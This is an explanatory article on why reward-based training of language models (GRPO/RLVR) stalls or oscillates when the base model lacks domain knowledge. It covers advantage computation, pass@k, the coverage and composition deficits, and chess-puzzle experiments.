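# Why reinforcement learning stalls or oscillates when a language model lacks domain knowledge

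## How reward-based training works and what the base model contributes

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers often improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better attempts more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name.

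RLVR has produced large gains on competition mathematics and programming. But when the starting model knows little about the domain, the reward may stay at zero, level off far below expert performance, or swing up and down with no lasting gain. Much of the reason is that the model learns only from text it has written itself.

### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and similar text. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter run of next-token prediction on text from the domains they care about. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given solutions. Preference tuning may follow, which trains the model toward answers that a judge prefers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. The base model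 is the model at the start of reward-based training, whichever of these stages it has been through.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate models for every stage of one open model family, so the size of each stage is known. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training used 100 billion, and adapting the model to long documents used another 50 or 100 billion. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine. The team also ran RLVR directly on the model these stages produced, without SFT, partly because the leading open experiments had all started from models whose pre-training data was secret. Without that data, it is hard to tell what a model learned through RLVR from what it had already learned in pre-training.

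An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) illustrates how much the choice of training text can matter. A small model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 2.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, both before and after training on 400 billion more tokens of general text. Training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, without any rewards, raised its score to 19.1%. Its score on the harder MATH benchmark rose from 3.2% to 14.4%.

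### One step of GRPO

The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), partly to save computing resources. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each attempt's score with a prediction of how well the model was likely to do. That prediction comes from a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops the second network. Instead, the model attempts the same question several times, and each score is compared with the average. DeepSeek at first scored attempts with a learned reward model. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) popularised pairing GRPO with rule-based checks. In *GRPO++*, Wolfe calls GRPO the most common optimiser for training reasoning models.

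Each training step begins with a batch of questions. For each question, the model writes G complete attempts, or rollouts, sampling every token at random from its own probabilities so that the attempts differ. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step. The training system also records the probability the model gave each sampled token.

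A verifier then scores each rollout. For a mathematics problem, it typically extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer.

Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than its group:

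Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. If G = 8 and two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because the group's own mean is subtracted from each reward.

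| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a group's first update equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by a contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts. An evenly split group therefore provides the strongest learning signal. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward provides none, and such groups become more common as the model's success rate moves away from one half.

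A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ because dividing favours questions on which the rollouts nearly all agree. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes a drawback of omitting it, which is that a hard question with one success in eight then counts for less, though it may be the one worth learning from.

The update raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it in the others. All the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so when a rollout ends in the right answer, the update reinforces its mistaken steps as much as its good ones.

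Clipping is the first of two devices that restrain the update. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the rollout. It then maximises the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where A is the token's advantage and ρ′ is ρ confined to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the token's original probability was 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the upward push stops once the probability reaches 0.12; if it is negative, the downward push stops at 0.08. Clipping does not limit the correction when the probability has fallen despite a positive advantage or risen despite a negative one.

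The second device is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty constrained the model only very weakly. Lambert notes that many later recipes for reasoning models turn the penalty off.

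After the update, the changed model generates the next batch of rollouts. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, stresses that the mathematics requires this. Clipping can handle rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, but rollouts from a much older version, or from a different model, corrupt the training signal, and the problem doesn't show up in the training loss.

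### What the base model contributes

The verifier has access to the right answer, but the model receives only a score for what it wrote. Training therefore can't reward a method that never appears in the rollouts, even if that method would have scored well.

Under DeepSeek's published settings, a rare solution has few chances to appear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by reward alone, went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 rollouts each time, or about 26 attempts per question. A solution that a model writes once in a thousand attempts has roughly a 2.5% chance of appearing in 26. Training on other questions can improve those odds in the meantime, and how much it can do so is central to the dispute over whether reward adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%,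 but the starting score indicates that the base model already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games through self-play alone, starting from random parameters with no human games to imitate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, explain why it is not yet practical to train language models this way, without a base model. The number of possible texts is enormous, and a randomly initialised model would almost never write one that earns a reward.

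They also measured how a better base model affects the results of reinforcement learning. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. The loss at the end of pre-training, which measures how badly a model predicts moves in games it has not seen, predicted the model's puzzle accuracy after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Longer pre-training also made the reward curve steeper. So a weak base model starts lower and also improves more slowly, at least in the early part of the curve, where most of these runs stopped. A test on mathematics gave similar results, although it covered only one model size.

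SFT trains the model to imitate text supplied by the developer. It raises the probability of that text even if the model would never have written it, so it can teach the model new facts, notation or whole methods. It also gives a signal at every token, while RLVR gives one number for an entire rollout. In Verma's search agent, for example, the search queries were at first malformed, so every rollout failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples got some rollouts to pass, and GRPO could then use the difference in reward between those and the ones that failed.

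A model trained by imitation may copy the form of a solution and little else. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) reports that SFT on outside solutions led to rigid, superficial copying and hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. Mixing the outside solutions into reinforcement learning worked better than SFT, and beat training on the model's own rollouts alone by 4.6 points on average. Reinforcement learning can also teach a strategy that no demonstration contains, but only if the model happens to find it while exploring.

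### Measuring what the model can do

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which can be much higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

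Drawing exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 sets of four attempts and 15 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed accuracy p̂ and compute 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ. That gives 0.68 here, and across repeated samples it comes out too low on average.

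When k equals the group size in GRPO, pass@k is the chance that a group contains at least one correct rollout. A developer can therefore measure the base model's pass@k before training to see how often GRPO will have a correct rollout to reinforce.

Training reward is the average score the verifier gives to rollouts on the training problems, while held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training. The two often rise together, but not always. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Tulu 3* describes a milder case, in which a weaker starting model reached the same training reward on GSM8K as a stronger one but usually did worse on the test problems. The reward can also include more than correctness. DeepSeek-R1's rules gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside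 the required tags, so under such a scheme the reward can rise before the model solves any more problems.

### Three reward curves

In a healthy run, the average reward climbs from the base model's initial level and rises more slowly as it nears the maximum. When the model lacks domain knowledge, the reward tends to stall or oscillate instead.

Some reward curves stay flat at zero because no rollouts pass, or too few do to raise the curve visibly. In Verma's first serious run, the reward was 0.000 for 156 consecutive steps on a task the model could not do at all.

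Other reward curves rise, sometimes quickly, and then flatten well below both the maximum and an expert's score. This may happen because the rewards within each group of responses no longer differ, but it is easy to mistake for a model that has finished learning.

In the remaining curves, the reward rises, falls back and rises again, and after many steps the model is little better than before. Part of this movement is noise from the choice of questions. If a model always solves half the questions in the pool and never solves the rest, its average over 32 randomly chosen questions will typically differ from 50% by about nine percentage points, even though the model has not changed. A swing counts as oscillation only if it is larger than that, or if it appears when the model is tested repeatedly on the same set of questions.

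## What it means for a base model to lack domain knowledge

Two base models can produce the same flat reward curve for different reasons. One may not know a rule that every solution needs, while the other may know all the rules but has never combined them. People describe both as lacking domain knowledge, and they say the same of models that never check their work or have trouble with unfamiliar notation. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to identify which one a model has before training it.

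### Four kinds of deficit

The simplest gap is a missing primitive, a single fact, rule or skill that a solution requires, such as the Hungarian word for "bridge" or the rule for how a knight moves in chess. A model that never learned the word will not produce it by reasoning longer. It fails when asked for the fact directly, and extra attempts succeed only by lucky guesses. Putting the fact into the prompt fixes the failure, provided nothing else is missing.

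A model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained small models on invented biographies and on questions about them, but left some relations between people out of all the training questions. On test questions involving one of these relations, accuracy was 3.7% when the model answered from memory and 69.5% when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

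A model may also have every primitive skill a task needs and still fail to combine them, so that it does well on each part of a test and badly on the whole. Cheng and colleagues asked for the occupation of the business partner of an organisation's chief editor. The prompt named the editor, and the model had to recall the rest. Their training data were enough to bring accuracy above 90% on questions that needed only memory and on questions that needed only the prompt, but a model trained on both kinds answered only 35% of the combined questions correctly. When the chain of relations was new, it answered 28% correctly.

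*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a parallel example from software agents, where an agent may learn to fetch the weather, search a database and update a calendar but still be unable to order these calls so that each uses the result of the one before.

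Some models know enough to solve a problem but lack habits of reasoning, so they make errors they could have caught. Letting them write more doesn't help because they don't use the extra space to check their work or try another approach.

The last deficit is unfamiliar notation or format. A guitarist who reads tablature may not recognise a favourite song in staff notation. A change in test accuracy when someone rewrites the same problem in a different form is a sign of this deficit. *TREAT* (2026) tested whether models could identify well-known theorems from equivalent but unusual formulas, and the best model scored 60.73%. Verma's agent had a similar format problem, as its malformed search queries kept its reward flat until a short round of SFT.

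Trouble with notation is easy to confuse with poor planning because both cause wrong answers on problems that look familiar. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates them by changing each problem in two ways. The first renames the variables and leaves the solution the same, so if accuracy drops only under this change, notation is the likely problem. The second changes the numbers and relations but keeps the overall plan, so a drop only here suggests that the model has trouble applying the plan in a new setting. If accuracy drops under both changes, the weakness is more general.

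### Reasoning habits in Qwen and Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of habits using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose Countdown partly because success depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge.

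Two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, received identical training of 250 PPO steps with four rollouts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

The team then looked for four habits in the models' writing. Verification is checking an intermediate result, and backtracking is abandoning an approach that isn't working. Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into smaller targets, and backward chaining is working from the desired result towards the given numbers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and also more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times Qwen's size.

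That is only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits directly. They briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. In two control runs, where the examples contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so longer answers alone do not explain the gain. Surprisingly, examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

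Llama also kept pace with Qwen after further pre-training on more varied text, 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages rich in these habits. This amounts to a small amount of mid-training. Llama did not keep pace after training on a control set of pages with few of the habits. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets into the same format, so the rewriting can't account for the difference.

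Both models could already do the four arithmetic operations that Countdown requires. The experiment is good evidence that a model with the necessary facts can stall because it doesn't check its work or backtrack, but it gives no reason to think that doing so would make up for missing facts.

A model can also stall because it knows only one method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model two types of problem in an unfamiliar number system: computing a result from a known starting value, and recovering an unknown starting value from the result. One copy was trained only to work forwards through the operations, another only to work backwards, and a third was trained on both methods. Before reinforcement learning, all three scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward-only model levelled off near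 60% and the backward-only model near 50%, while the model with both methods passed 95%.

### Full-solution support and primitive coverage

Ordinary accuracy can hide such differences, so *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two other properties of the base model. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when it does not have to work out which step comes next.

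Pass@K measures support, where K is the largest number of attempts the developer's budget allows. Guessable answers inflate it, so Qu recommends reading a sample of the successful rollouts to check whether the reasoning is sound. A score of zero does not prove that the model cannot solve a problem. After 64 failures in 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

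To measure primitive coverage, the tester needs a correct solution from a person, a program or a stronger model, divided into steps. For each step, the tester supplies the correct intermediate state, names the operation and records how often the model carries it out. If qⱼ is the success rate on step j of problem x, then the coverage is the lowest of these rates:

c(x) = minⱼ qⱼ

Suppose the rates for three steps are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20. Their average is a respectable 0.72, but the weak step will ruin most solutions, and the minimum of 0.20 reflects that. But one badly worded test question can greatly lower the minimum. The minimum also depends on how many steps the tester divides the solution into, so Qu advises reporting overall success rates as well.

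When a model can do the steps of a problem but not the whole, a handoff curve helps to locate the difficulty. The tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), the chance that it completes the rest. H(0) is its success rate without help, and H(t) − H(0) is the composition gap. If a model never solves a four-step problem alone but finishes it 90% of the time when given the first two steps, it can handle the last two steps but has trouble reaching them. The tester can then compare kinds of help, such as naming the next operation or giving only the current state, to see whether the model struggles to choose operations or to chain them.

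Qu uses support and coverage to distinguish three regimes. If both are high, the model is in the amplification regime, where reinforcement learning can increase the frequency of solutions the model already writes. Pass@1 should then rise much more than pass@K. Training may still be slow, because a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts is far harder to reinforce than one that appears once in five.

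A model with high coverage but low support is composition-limited, meaning it can perform the steps but rarely or never combines them into a full solution. Reward alone may be enough if the model occasionally produces a complete solution. Otherwise, Qu suggests worked examples that combine steps, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress.

When coverage and support are both low, the model is acquisition-limited, and some of the necessary skills appear to be missing or unreliable. Qu suggests teaching these skills through SFT, mid-training or imitation of a stronger model, before reinforcement learning or alongside it.

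In the remaining case, support is high and coverage is low, meaning the model solves the problem but fails on steps it supposedly needs. Qu treats this as a sign of faulty measurement and recommends reading the successful rollouts. The model may be using a different valid method, or the step tests may be badly designed. If the reasoning doesn't support the answer, the model may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut, and Qu predicts that its success will transfer poorly to new problems.

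The framework fits some of the four deficits better than others. Missing primitives correspond to the acquisition-limited regime, and uncombined primitives to the composition-limited regime. A habit such as backtracking has no obvious place in the framework, because a polished reference solution contains no failed attempts. Unfamiliar notation can lower either measure, depending on how the tester writes the questions.

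### Qu's experiment with two string operations

Qu tested the framework on a task in which training could control exactly which primitives a model knew. The task applies two operations to five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 47215 becomes 72154. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 47215 becomes 77215. Applying F and then G to 47215 gives 02154. Every problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checks all the intermediate strings as well as the final one.

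*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar setting and found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine string functions that it knew only separately. Qu started with three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) and varied what they learned before reinforcement learning. Some versions learned only F through SFT, and others learned both F and G. Qu then gave some versions of each kind 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two operations.

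Before reinforcement learning, each version made 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out problems. It then received 150 GRPO updates, with a reward only for a fully correct sequence of steps. Qu repeated this training with three random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives pass@1 before and after.

| SFT before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
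| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, plus 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, plus 300 combined examples | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

The versions that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none of them solved any held-out problems in 9,600 attempts per model. The two Qwen models still solved none afterwards, because GRPO had no correct combination to reinforce.

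Gemma rose from 0 to 0.476 from what looked like the same starting point as Qwen. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Its support on the training problems was therefore tiny but not zero, which the held-out test had not shown. After training, its pass@64 was 0.500, barely above its pass@1, so it solved some problems almost every time and the rest not at all. Qu gives the training-prompt count only for Gemma, so a difference in initial support probably explains the contrast with Qwen, but this has not been demonstrated.

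The results for the versions that learned only F and then saw 300 combined examples are hard to reconcile with the framework. Before reinforcement learning, these versions solved at most 0.5% of attempts. They also almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, so their primitive coverage was close to zero. All three still improved, while two of the three models with perfect coverage and no observed support did not. These three had evidently learned to use G inside a longer solution without being able to perform it alone when asked.

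Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what support already predicts. Learning G first did make the combined examples more useful, since after 100 of them the versions that had already learned G solved some problems and the others solved none. But this benefit shows up in support itself, so measuring support would have been enough to predict the outcome.

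Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence for the second axis. They compared models with similar starting accuracy on questions that combine answering from memory with answering from the prompt. One model had learned the two skills separately, while others had imitated a small number of answers that combined them. After identical reinforcement learning, the first model nearly doubled its accuracy and the others hardly improved. Models that had learned only one of the skills also generalised poorly. However, equal accuracy on single attempts doesn't guarantee equal pass@K, so this comparison does not fully separate coverage from support.

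Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a result similar to Qu's with two Qwen models. Their model had learned the individual types of arithmetic problem, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement unless SFT had included some chains of two. They note the tension with the success Yuan and colleagues reported. Gemma's six prompts suggest one way to reconcile the findings. Some models described as never having combined their skills may do so very rarely, while others do not do so at all.

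### Why low prediction error does not guarantee support

Pre-training minimises the model's average error in predicting the next token. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this average can be a poor guide to support. The paper uses "coverage" to describe whole responses, so the term is closer to Qu's full-solution support than to primitive coverage.

They define the coverage profile as

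Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

x is a prompt, and y is a response drawn from the training distribution. π(y|x) is the probability of y in that distribution, and π̂(y|x) is its probability under the model. The profile is the share of responses that are at least N times as likely in the training distribution as under the model, so smaller is better. If a response has probability 0.2 in the data and 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 200, so the model fails to cover it at N = 100 but covers it at N = 1,000.

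Chen and colleagues prove that a model needs a good coverage profile to do well under Best-of-N, and that such a profile is also enough. Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, its success rate is pass@N. They leave open how much coverage reinforcement learning needs, but evidence from other work suggests that training fails without any.

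Prediction error is an average, while coverage depends on how often the ratio above is very large. The KL divergence between the data and the model is the mean logarithm of that ratio, and lowering the usual training loss lowers it. Suppose model A matches the data exactly on 95% of responses but makes the other 5% about 22,000 times too rare. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the mean is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Model B makes every response 2.7 times too rare, which gives a mean of about 1. Model A has the lower error, but at N = 1,000 it misses 5% of responses and model B misses none.

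Response length is a second complication, because developers usually quote the error per token, while a reward depends on the whole response. A model that gives each correct token 99% of the probability it should have looks nearly perfect by per-token error. Over 1,000 tokens, however, the shortfalls multiply, and the model produces the full correct response about 23,000 times less often than it should.

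A high average error doesn't prove that coverage is poor. If a rare response never appeared in the training sample, a model may give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only that one response. Chen and colleagues show that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the average error, which they call the coverage principle. But this result is about coverage of the training data. If correct solutions in some domain are almost absent from that data, a model that matches it closely will rarely produce them.

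In another of their experiments, the error fell while coverage got worse. A small model learned to find paths through graphs, each of which had four valid paths. The path shown in the training data followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model couldn't tell the two groups apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened as the model favoured the common rule over the rare one.

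In a simplified case, a model that can't tell which rule applies gives each rule's path a probability of one half, so its KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Shifting the probabilities to 90% and 10% reduces the divergence to about 0.33. But on the less common graphs, the model then produces the right path in one attempt out of ten instead of one out of two.

This is consistent with the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which pre-training loss did predict accuracy after reinforcement learning. Loss can be a good guide across similar models trained on similar data and still mislead when the data mix common and rare kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing among saved versions of a model. For each candidate, it counts how many held-out examples each other version gives at least N times as much probability. It then selects the candidate whose highest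 count is lowest.

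## Chess: a plateau traced to missing knowledge

Chess is a good domain for studying the effects of missing knowledge. General-purpose models with a few billion parameters play it badly, but a chess engine can grade any move, so a reward is always available. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on chess puzzles with GRPO. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off far below expert play. They concluded that the models had too little chess knowledge and that reward alone might not make up for it.

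### Training on puzzles

The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The puzzles came from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle gives a position and a sequence of moves that leads to a win or a clear advantage. Hwang and colleagues split these sequences into single decisions, which gave them 19,200 positions with one best move each.

The prompt described the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the pieces row by row and uses digits for runs of empty squares. It also listed every legal move and included a short reminder of how each piece moves. The model wrote out its reasoning and then named a move, producing eight rollouts per position. Each run lasted 150 steps with 128 positions per step, so training went through the data exactly once.

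Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was the probability of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a separate chess network. That network has 270 million parameters and solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles. Both rewards added 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for writing in English.

With a sparse reward, many groups contain no correct move. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often untrained models find one, using Hwang's prompt template with a different move notation. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B chose the puzzle's solution in 5.7% and 8.9% of attempts, respectively. If those rates were the same for every position, a group of eight attempts would include the right move about 38% of the time for the 3B model and 53% for the 7B model. Since some positions are harder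 than others, the true figures are probably lower.

Even when a group contains no correct move, some rollouts may be better formatted than others, and the resulting update trains the model on formatting but not on chess. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a difference of 0.1 in the formatting reward can produce advantages as large as a difference of 1 would.

The dense reward avoids this problem because two wrong moves usually earn different scores. It also passes on some of the chess network's knowledge, so Hwang and colleagues describe it as a form of distillation. But the amount is small, since eight rollouts on 19,200 positions yield at most 153,600 scores, while the chess network learned from 15 billion scored moves, about 100,000 times as many.

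### Where accuracy levelled off

The test set had 10,000 new puzzles, and a model solved a puzzle only if it found every move in the sequence. With the dense reward, all three models levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved. Hwang and colleagues cite 66.5% for chess models rated 1800 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, and put human experts at 60–80%. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of models that reason without writing their reasoning down, reports a similar plateau with separately written training code.

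These figures are for whole puzzles, so accuracy on single moves was probably higher. For example, a model that finds each move 53% of the time, independently, will solve 28% of two-move puzzles.

The sparse reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. One published response from the Llama run is a long string of unrelated words, so training seems to have damaged the model's ability to write without teaching it chess. The dense reward also beat SFT that trained on the best moves without any reasoning.

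Hwang and colleagues then considered whether the models knew enough chess but reasoned badly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on about 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model. The traces evaluated the position, compared candidate moves and justified a choice. Both models then wrote much more thorough analyses, but their accuracy plateaued at a similar level, and Llama did worse than it had without the traces.

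They also varied the prompt. Without the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing useful. Learning was also much worse when moves were written in the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format instead of Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN). In SAN, which most chess books use, a knight's move to f3 is Nf3, while UCI gives the starting and finishing squares, as in g1f3. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more SAN in pre-training. Other changes made little difference to the final result, including giving the history of the game instead of the current position and rewarding a move's rank instead of its win probability.

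Zhang and colleagues point out that SAN marks a check with + and a checkmate with #, so the list of legal moves contains hints. In one published response, Qwen2.5-3B considers the move Qg7#, describes it as "direct but risky", and chooses it. The move carries no risk because it is checkmate, as the # shows. A model that always picked a move marked # would find every immediate checkmate without knowing how the pieces move. UCI has no such marks, so the drop in performance with UCI may come partly from losing these hints.

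### Two tests of chess knowledge

Hwang and colleagues used two tests to find out what the models knew before reinforcement learning. In the first, the model received a position and one to five legal moves, and had to write the resulting position in FEN. All six models scored 0.0% in both their base and instruction-tuned versions.

The second test offered two moves and asked which was better, so guessing would give 50%.

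| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.7% | 52.4% |

The instruction-tuned models did little better than chance, and the base models scored below chance. Ignorance of chess cannot explain a score below chance, because a model that knows nothing should still be right half the time. The most likely reason is that the base models gave many answers in an unusable form. Hwang and colleagues say they included the instruction-tuned versions because these follow the required format better.

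The models' written reasoning also suggests that they could not follow the position. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B, after training with the dense reward, had to choose a move for White. It described White as having two queens and a rook on the first rank, but White had one queen, no rooks, and only the king on the first rank. The model went through the legal moves methodically and chose to capture a pawn with the queen, calling this "the most aggressive and threatening" option, although Black could then take the queen. White could have captured an undefended rook instead, but the model had dismissed that move as defensive.

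### Does missing knowledge explain the plateau?

The argument for missing knowledge depends partly on the claim that the models had reached their limit. Hwang's runs lasted only 150 steps and made a single pass through the data. Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their chess models for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and accuracy on single attempts was still rising. They warn that nobody can reliably estimate a model's ceiling from a run that stops before the curve has flattened. Hwang's curves had flattened, but a curve can stay level for a while and then rise again, so 150 steps cannot establish a permanent limit.

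Another claim is that the reward did not cause the plateau, since accuracy levelled off even with a dense reward that gave useful feedback on wrong moves. But a model may still keep trying the same few moves and never find the best one. Zhang and colleagues propose forcing it to try others. If none of the eight rollouts contains the best move, their method removes the moves already tried from the list of allowed moves and samples again, for up to four rounds.

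With the same total number of rollouts, this method beat ordinary GRPO on held-out puzzles for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 3B model trained this way also outperformed the 7B model trained with ordinary GRPO. Zhang and colleagues added no chess text and used the same engine scores for both methods, so some of the shortfall under ordinary GRPO came from poor exploration. Missing knowledge could still be a cause, because a model with little chess knowledge is poor at picking which untried moves to explore.

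Hwang's models adopted the style of the o3 traces, but this didn't help them. That is reasonable evidence that they lacked something other than good reasoning habits. They had only a thousand examples, but in the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, a brief round of imitation was enough to teach a model to backtrack and check its work. We can infer little from this about whether a larger set of examples could have taught Hwang's models chess.

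The two knowledge tests are the most direct evidence, but the first is very strict, because a single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each of the 64 squares right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect board only 3.8% of the time. FEN adds to the difficulty, because moving one piece can change several digits, and the model's tokenizer may merge neighbouring characters into one token. A model could therefore score 0.0% because it doesn't know how a knight moves, or because it knows but makes small mistakes in copying the board. The two-move test is easier to interpret, and it suggests that the models had little sense of which moves are good.

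It is also unclear what kind of knowledge was missing. The prompt already stated the basic rules and listed the legal moves, so a lack of those facts probably doesn't explain the plateau. The models seem to have lacked the ability to use the rules, by working out the board position after a move and judging whether it is good. People acquire this ability through practice rather than from a rulebook.

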